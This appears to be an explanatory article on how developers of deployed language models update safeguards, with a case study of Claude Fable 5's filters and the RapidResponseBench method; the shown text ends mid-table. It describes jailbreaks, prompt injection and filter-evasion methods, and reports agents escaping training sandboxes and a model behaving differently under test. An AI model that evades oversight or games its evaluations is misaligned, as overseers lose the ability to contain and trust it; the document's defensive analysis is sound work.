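# Why the safeguards of deployed language models are updated repeatedly, and how

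## What can be changed after release, and why one fix is not enough

A large language model generates text using its weights, the billions of numbers it acquires in training. It is a deployed model once the public or a company's customers use it. Its developer adds safeguards, or defences, which are anything in the weights or around the model that lowers the chance of harmful output. Developers usually change these safeguards after release by retraining filters, rewriting instructions or adjusting the weights, and they sometimes withdraw a change that went wrong. A safety update is any such change to a deployed model's safeguards short of training a new model from scratch.

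Many of these updates respond to two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does so for a whole class of harmful requests. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as browsing or sending email. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent may follow them when it reads them.

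### The parts that a developer can change

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats a deployed system as a stack that includes the weights, prompts, memory, connected tools, monitoring and human operators. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same sentence from an attacker may be harmless in a closed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The quickest way to address a fault in the weights may therefore be to change another part of the stack.

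The deepest kind of update changes the model's weights, usually through fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. To alter what a model refuses, the developer collects requests together with the answers it wants, trains the model on them, and then checks that nothing else has changed. This generally takes days or weeks. Fine-tuning is also used for unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces or relies on chosen data. Changes to the weights still work when somebody has switched off the outer filters. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to refuse questions about toxins can make it refuse a biology student too, or can undo a protection gained in an earlier update (a safety regression). Fine-tuning also only makes a behaviour more or less likely, without guaranteeing it or ruling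 it out.

A recent case shows how quickly safeguards can change. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a biosecurity organisation's tests of the flagship model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. One test asks an agent to get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and a week later it had a variant that refused 100%. All the variants shared one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and differed in their safeguards, so the repair may have involved more than new weights. Configurations with the full production safeguards blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would not have encountered the gap. A user with a jailbreak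 for the filters, or with special permission to work without them, could have.

None of this helps once a developer has published the weights for download, because the developer can release a better version but cannot change the copies other people already run.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, is much easier to change. The operator edits the text, and the change can take effect within minutes if the operator skips testing. This suits faults that can be described in a sentence, such as a wrong tone or a missing referral to a helpline. But the model reads these instructions in the same stream as everything else, and nothing forces it to give them priority. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* states that prompt injection "cannot be solved by system prompts alone", and describes fixed rules outside the model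 that limit which links its agent can open. Users also manage to extract system prompts, so Natanzi and Tang advise against keeping secrets in them.

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and can block them. The developer can retrain and replace it without changing the main model, as Anthropic did more than once with the classifiers of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The developer can do this in days once it has examples of a new attack. The classifier gives each request a score and blocks those that reach a threshold, which the developer can change even more quickly. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, which are called false positives. To make false positives less disruptive, some developers use a fallback, sending the blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

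Because harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It blocks 9,500 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports OpenAI's early internal finding that a new detector of child-abuse images cut the number needing human review by 48% and caught roughly as many abusive images as before, though this result is for images, not conversations. Attackers also look for wording that the classifier does not recognise.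 Natanzi and Tang list changes of script, language, formatting and word boundaries among the ways to get a request past a filter while preserving its meaning.

Account and access rules restrict users without changing the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, describes measures of this type. According to Kumari, when ChatGPT flags an attempt to obtain child sexual abuse material, it removes the conversation, shows a warning and suspends the user for 24 hours; repeated attempts can lead to account closure and a police report. A suspension takes effect at once, but a banned user can try to open another account, and these rules do not protect well-meaning users who receive dangerous advice from the model.

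Access also covers what an agent can reach. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka of the firm Concentric AI argues that controls on a model's behaviour reduce the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero, whereas an agent cannot leak a file it cannot read. His firm has a commercial interest in the argument, but the logic holds. Restricting access also limits what an agent can do, since an assistant without access to a mailbox cannot answer email.

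Monitoring catches what the other parts let through. The developer can add a new detection rule quickly, and its investigators can connect requests that look innocent individually. But monitoring cannot take back an answer that somebody has already received. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, involving a research model rather than a deployed one, shows the delay that can follow detection. An agent in training used a fault in the network's name-lookup system to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

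### How OpenAI stacks its safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines these parts. OpenAI calls the approach defence in depth and names four layers. Alignment is training that makes the model behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing restrict the files, tools and networks the model can access. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring and response look for odd behaviour and allow staff to step in. According to 日本時事新聞, if one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or at least raise an alarm.

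OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. While it is still training a model, it does not trust alignment to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet and monitors it. Employees then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. By public release, OpenAI relies mostly on alignment, classifiers and after-the-fact investigation, because a product that has to act in the world can't do its job in isolation. A safety review of both the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage. After release, OpenAI searches for users who pursue cyberattacks or biological weapons, combining evidence across accounts. It reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for vetted defenders and researchers, through its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences.

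OpenAI wrote this description of its own practice after its models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. In the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a "loss of control". The suit concerns how OpenAI contains its agents and provides little evidence about how well ChatGPT's filters work, but it is still a reason to look for measurements in addition to OpenAI's own description.

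Adversarial distillation means using a model's outputs without permission to train another model, which can then have the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports changes to training, classifiers and the programming interface, along with investigations of coordinated attempts. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the private reasoning a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that recovered this reasoning, averaged 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated protections. Because the model and its safeguards changed together, we can't tell from these figures which change caused the drop, or whether any one change would have been enough.

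### Four pressures

Developers keep updating safeguards for four reasons. First, users, researchers and attackers keep finding weaknesses that nobody knew about at release. Second, laws impose recurring duties while a model is on the market. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act among the requirements the company's practices have to match. Third, people ask developers to remove their personal data, as European privacy law often entitles them to do. Fourth, retraining is expensive, so developers usually respond to the other three pressures by updating the existing model's safeguards rather than training a new model.

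The usual rule of thumb for the computing that training takes is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of words that it reads. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, another four.

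For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. The initial training therefore takes 1.5 million times as many operations as the fine-tuning. This ratio depends only on the two quantities of text, so it would be the same for a larger model.

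Frontier models take far more computation to train than this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released that July. That is nearly 700 times the figure for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table converts the three totals into time on a single chip, assuming the chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for the Nvidia H100.

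| Training run | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 20 minutes |
| The same model from scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57 years |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's 2025 estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 40,000 years |

Developers spread the work over many chips. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would take about five months to complete the Grok 4 total, and could do nothing else during that time.

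The comparison slightly understates the compute that fine-tuning needs. Developers often go over the examples several times and discard failed attempts, and in reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and feedback, it must also generate the answers it learns from. Even if all this multiplied the update's compute by a thousand, the update would still use less than a thousandth of what the original training used. That difference alone would make it odd to train a new model to close one jailbreak, and no developer will do so.

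### What the compute figure leaves out

A new model needs many new safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, covers topics including jailbreaks in single messages and long conversations, prompt injection, medical answers, the treatment of users under 18, deception, and unplanned communication between agents. Nearly thirty pages deal with whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own evaluations. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported assessments of the next version's biological, chemical and cyber abilities and its capacity to improve AI systems.

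The safety work expected of developers is growing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not yet reached its goal of a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation. EconoTimes reports that the company has already held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its current safety standards.

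A small update avoids most of this, because the developer can test only what it thinks it has changed. But such limited testing can miss a safety regression, which is by definition a change the developer did not intend and may not have thought to test for. Successor models can also regress. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what both of its new models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

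Changing a model can also disrupt the companies that build on it, because they write prompts to suit its behaviour and software that relies on its answers having a certain format. If a hospital uses a tool to summarise notes on overdoses, a new model might score better on every public test and still refuse some of those notes or put the dose in a different place. The hospital would have to check the whole tool again before relying on it. Developers therefore tend to keep the old version running beside the new one for a while, which also keeps the old version's weaknesses in use. Retraining a classifier disrupts customers much less, because every request it lets through gets the same answer as before. Customers also complicate a rollback, which restores the version before an update, because some of them may have already adapted to the update.

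### Why testing before release does not find everything

All this would matter less if developers could find the faults before anyone used the model. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, is now routine, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' safety policies schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. By scheduling evaluations after release, developers acknowledge that the earlier tests will miss something.

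One fix is not enough partly because a model handles far more requests in use than in testing. If a fault appears once in a million ordinary requests, a developer that runs 100,000 test requests has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a service with 100 million requests a day will produce it about 100 times a day. Even if 10,000 requests drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which at 100 million requests a day allows up to about 30,000 failures a day.

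In practice the problem is worse, because test requests are not a random sample of what users will send. Users write in languages the testers do not speak, paste in files the testers did not anticipate and keep conversations going for weeks. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, release suddenly increases the number and kinds of users, tasks and settings, and some of those users intend harm. Testers also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, got revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI has since given four outside evaluators deeper access to its models and systems, hoping they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted by ITPro.

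A newer problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and more testers will not fully solve this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this behavior than its predecessor, according to the passages of OpenAI's report that thezvi quotes. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's list of its safety research, includes a study of the gap between how agents behave in evaluations and in real use. Where such a gap exists, a good test score overstates the safety of the deployed model, and repeating the same test does not help.

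Attackers, unlike ordinary users, adjust their approach in response to what they find. Natanzi and Tang distinguish the person who simply sends prompts from the adaptive adversary, who sends many queries and uses each reply to improve the next. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 300 independent rewordings has a 95% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from the failures should need fewer. One success is enough, because the attacker can post the wording for others to copy. The developer's tests covered only attacks that existed before outsiders could experiment on the safeguard. Once an update blocks the published wording, attackers start again on the updated version.

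## Claude Fable 5: five months of changes to one model's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters it knew were too broad. Three weeks later it tightened the cybersecurity filter further because the US government had acted on a report of a bypass. In August and September it loosened the filters because they were blocking too many ordinary questions.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a product with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, so it added safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, but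 that figure covers all users. A biologist would have met the fallback much more often, because Anthropic set most biology and chemistry requests to trigger it.

### The safety margin

Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify than spam, because a request to find the weak point in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic sorts such requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), are routine for security professionals but look the same as a crime. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to block everything prohibited or high-risk and to answer everything benign. It considered low-risk requests mostly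 acceptable but still blocked a large share of them.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this deliberate overblocking a safety margin. The classifier lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so it also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin, like a lower threshold, catches more attacks but produces more false positives. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

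A simple cost calculation shows why a developer might do this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of answering is higher than the expected cost of blocking:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block every request with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful. This rule blocks requests just above that threshold even though they are almost certainly harmless.

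Fallback reduces F, the harm done by a wrong block. If it cuts F to a tenth, the line moves to about 1 in 10,000 and the best margin widens. The calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are right, which is least likely for an attack that nobody has tried before.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that fools the classifier slightly may unlock only requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to stop every jailbreak. Before launch, an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing. The company also began keeping all traffic to the model, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that its staff could study new attacks and find false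 positives.

### A safeguard that users could not see

AI researchers prompted the first reversal, which came within a day of launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they had found a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card about requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would deliberately answer these requests less effectively, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic.

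Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said this strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson added that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

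The secrecy affected a small share of traffic, but it also made the classifier's mistakes harder to correct. A user who sees a fallback notice can complain that the request was harmless, and Anthropic can use the complaint to correct the classifier. Users who aren't told that an answer was weakened may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

### The export-control directive

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's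 own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that night.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the use of both novel. The department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

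A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the restrictions. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, but officials did over the following days, mostly anonymously.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest account under his own name. He wrote that the government had passed on a warning about the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A White House official said that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and believed it had proof, according to *Inside What Led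 the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Another official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These officials objected to the company's conduct as much as to the fault itself. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that the exchanges had destroyed trust. Fox Business' sources also said the government had told Anthropic to treat the release as the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic disputed this account. According to that source, the first call gave no details and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and the company never refused to fix anything.

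A person familiar with the matter also told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion was the real reason, no change to Fable 5's filters could have addressed it, because Mythos ran with fewer filters by design.

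Some outsiders suspected that the order was politically motivated. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was really the reason for it. He pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and its readiness to weaken other export controls.

### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the findings the company had seen as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company then tried to reproduce the Amazon results with other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from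 using Fable 5. Anthropic added that if regulators recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, no company could release a model.

This is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in the report. It can't show what the same technique would have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have found things that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos, but administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If true, this would make the incident very serious, but the officials offered no test results. Amazon said that it does not share the details of such discussions with governments.

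The two sides would still partly disagree even if they accepted the same test results. Anthropic was asking how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than without it. The officials seem to have asked whether a safeguard the company had advertised had failed, and how quickly the company would respond. A government can reasonably care about response time even when the first fault is minor, because a later one may be serious. That concern would justify demanding a repair, but it is a weak reason for withdrawing the product from all its users, especially in a letter that did not name the fault.

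### The July classifier

Anthropic's engineers worked with the government and Amazon on the repair. They trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had already allowed Mythos 5 back for some US organisations on 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company measured this itself, and the figure covers only that one known attack, not variations on it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This judgement is notable because the same department had issued the directive, but Anthropic relays it without numbers.

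Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about overblocking after the June launch. The update's main benefit was that it allowed the model to return. If Anthropic was right about the severity of the bypass, the update prevented very little harm and made the product worse for programmers, who are a large group of customers.

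Anthropic changed its procedures as well. It opened a reward programme for outsiders who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

### August: fewer biology fallbacks

At launch, the biology filter blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company did this so that people in other fields could use the model immediately. Otherwise, the company would have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Its tests had suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere, and the difference between medicine and weapons research can be slight. Making a live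 vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

To narrow the filter, Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block and what to allow. The new rules described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested the result. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually went through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less.

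The 85% reduction is Anthropic's own measurement and covers all fallbacks, justified or not, so it is almost no help in judging whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose users send a million biology requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the old classifier diverts 800,000, including 99 of the harmful ones. After an 85% reduction, the new classifier diverts 120,000. Those could include 99 harmful requests or only 80, because harmful requests are too small a share of the total to noticeably affect the percentage.

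Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It published no rate of missed harmful requests from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a decision to accept more risk. Anthropic's description suggests that both contributed, since it says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and the boundary also moved to allow more.

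### September: Fable 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Fable 5.1. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. These figures measure different things, because an intervention may be a correct block, and both rest on Anthropic's estimate. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares the new model's false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier made them more frequent.

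Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. This is almost certainly the August improvement rather than a new one, because Anthropic says in the system card that it deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Some of the drop in cybersecurity blocks came from a decision to allow a whole class of requests, which reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The same search is still blocked in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute it. This rule favours defenders, who usually have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often do not.

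The cyber filter now works in two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that monitors the main model's internal activity during each conversation. It screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks those conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the filter on harmful exchanges made to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks generated by its automated red-teamers. Flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8.

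For this update, Anthropic tested whether the filter still caught harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the top score on its set of harmful cyber examples. That is reassuring, and more than Anthropic published about biology, but a test with a top score can't show whether the filter became slightly worse at catching harder examples. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, see when the filter blocked it, and go back and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

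Outside contractors tested Fable 5.1 before release, and Anthropic published their results in the same system card. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced one with help from a less capable model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security company Gray Swan ran its automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and it extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Because only 100 harmful questions were tested, the true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%.

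*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, describes an earlier test that was independent of Anthropic's release process. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found no universal attack for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200, whereas finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used publicly documented techniques and calls its standard a minimum. The test also predates the August and September changes, so its results cannot show whether looser filters let more through.

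Anthropic could get closer to an answer by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of real requests and having experts judge every request where the two disagree. It already keeps the traffic for 30 days. It has not published such a comparison, so for biology it is unknown how much the most popular update reduced safety.

On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards and listed a newer version of the model, Fable 5.2, among those it had tested. The figures it announced for Fable 5.2 cover reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They do not show how its filters compare with those of Fable 5.1.

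### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute showed that developers and officials had no shared way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a framework for this, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar framework. Both rate a jailbreak on four criteria. The table gives Anthropic's descriptions of the two ends of each scale.

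| Anthropic's criterion | The Forum's name for it | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Works on one narrow target | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
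| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

In its draft, Anthropic adds up the scores to set a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the sum understates the danger, for instance when a narrow technique has revealed a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

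The Forum's version rates each criterion from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that capability gain and scope make up severity, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood, and severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how low or high the final rating can be. It scores three when the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, and zero when ordinary policies and security practice should deal with the finding. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework should help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

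Anthropic's scheme gives a clear score for the Amazon report only after someone has established what the bypass unlocked. If weaker models could do everything it unlocked, capability gain is zero and the case is informational. If it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials claimed, the first two scores would be close to the maximum. Both sides could at least have used the scheme to identify the experiment they needed, which was the comparison with other models that Anthropic carried out after the suspension. The scheme does not specify who should run that experiment, and a developer grading a fault in its own product has an interest in a low score.

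Another difficulty is that both frameworks measure capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw before it was known would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This makes sense for setting priorities, but the comparison also includes other companies' AI models, so a developer that releases a powerful model with poor safeguards lowers the severity score of everyone else's jailbreaks. FAR.AI's results suggest that this effect could become large, since a universal jailbreak cost $58 on one model and more than $14,200 on another. If regulators used the scores to decide when to intervene, they would need a separate measure of the total harm attackers can do, which can rise while every individual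 jailbreak scores zero.

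## RapidResponseBench: blocking a class of attacks after seeing one example

In July 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity filter to block one reported technique. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a general method for such repairs. It argued that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and update the safeguards quickly enough to limit the damage, rather than keep looking for a defence that never fails.

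Fixed defences had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest within hours of release. Researchers had spent a decade on a similar problem in image recognition, where small changes to a picture can make a system misidentify it. Thousands of papers had brought only "limited progress".

A quick update helps little if attackers can get around it by changing a few words. Peng and colleagues therefore built RapidResponseBench, a public set of tests that measures how well a defence blocks a whole class of attacks after its developer has seen one or a few examples.

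### From one example to a new filter

The method starts after an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not in time to stop it, because a careful review may be too slow or expensive to run while the model is writing.

The developer then gives the successful attack to a language model and asks for variants, a step Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. In the experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct first summarised the strategy behind the example and then applied it to different harmful goals. It made 1,000 attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over the goals. A classifier given only the original attack might learn to recognise its subject. Variants that change the subject but keep the strategy make the classifier more likely to learn the strategy. The method worked even though many of the attempts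 were poor imitations.

Next, the developer mixes the attacks and their variants, 5,000 to 6,000 in all, with an equal number of harmless requests and fine-tunes the input classifier on the mixture. This classifier checks requests but not answers. Without harmless examples, it could score perfectly in training by blocking everything. Peng and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, and took the harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of questions people had asked ChatGPT.

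The last step is to reset the threshold. Suppose the old classifier blocked 20 of 10,000 harmless requests and the retrained one, at the same threshold, blocks 50. The developer raises the threshold until the new classifier also blocks only 20, and only then counts how many attacks get through. Otherwise the new classifier might look better only because it blocks more of everything.

### Five ways to use the examples

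Fine-tuning the classifier was one of five defences that Peng and colleagues compared. All five learned from the observed attacks and their variants.

| Defence | How it works | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on attacks and harmless requests | Largest reduction in attack success, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Strong on known attacks, much weaker on modified ones |
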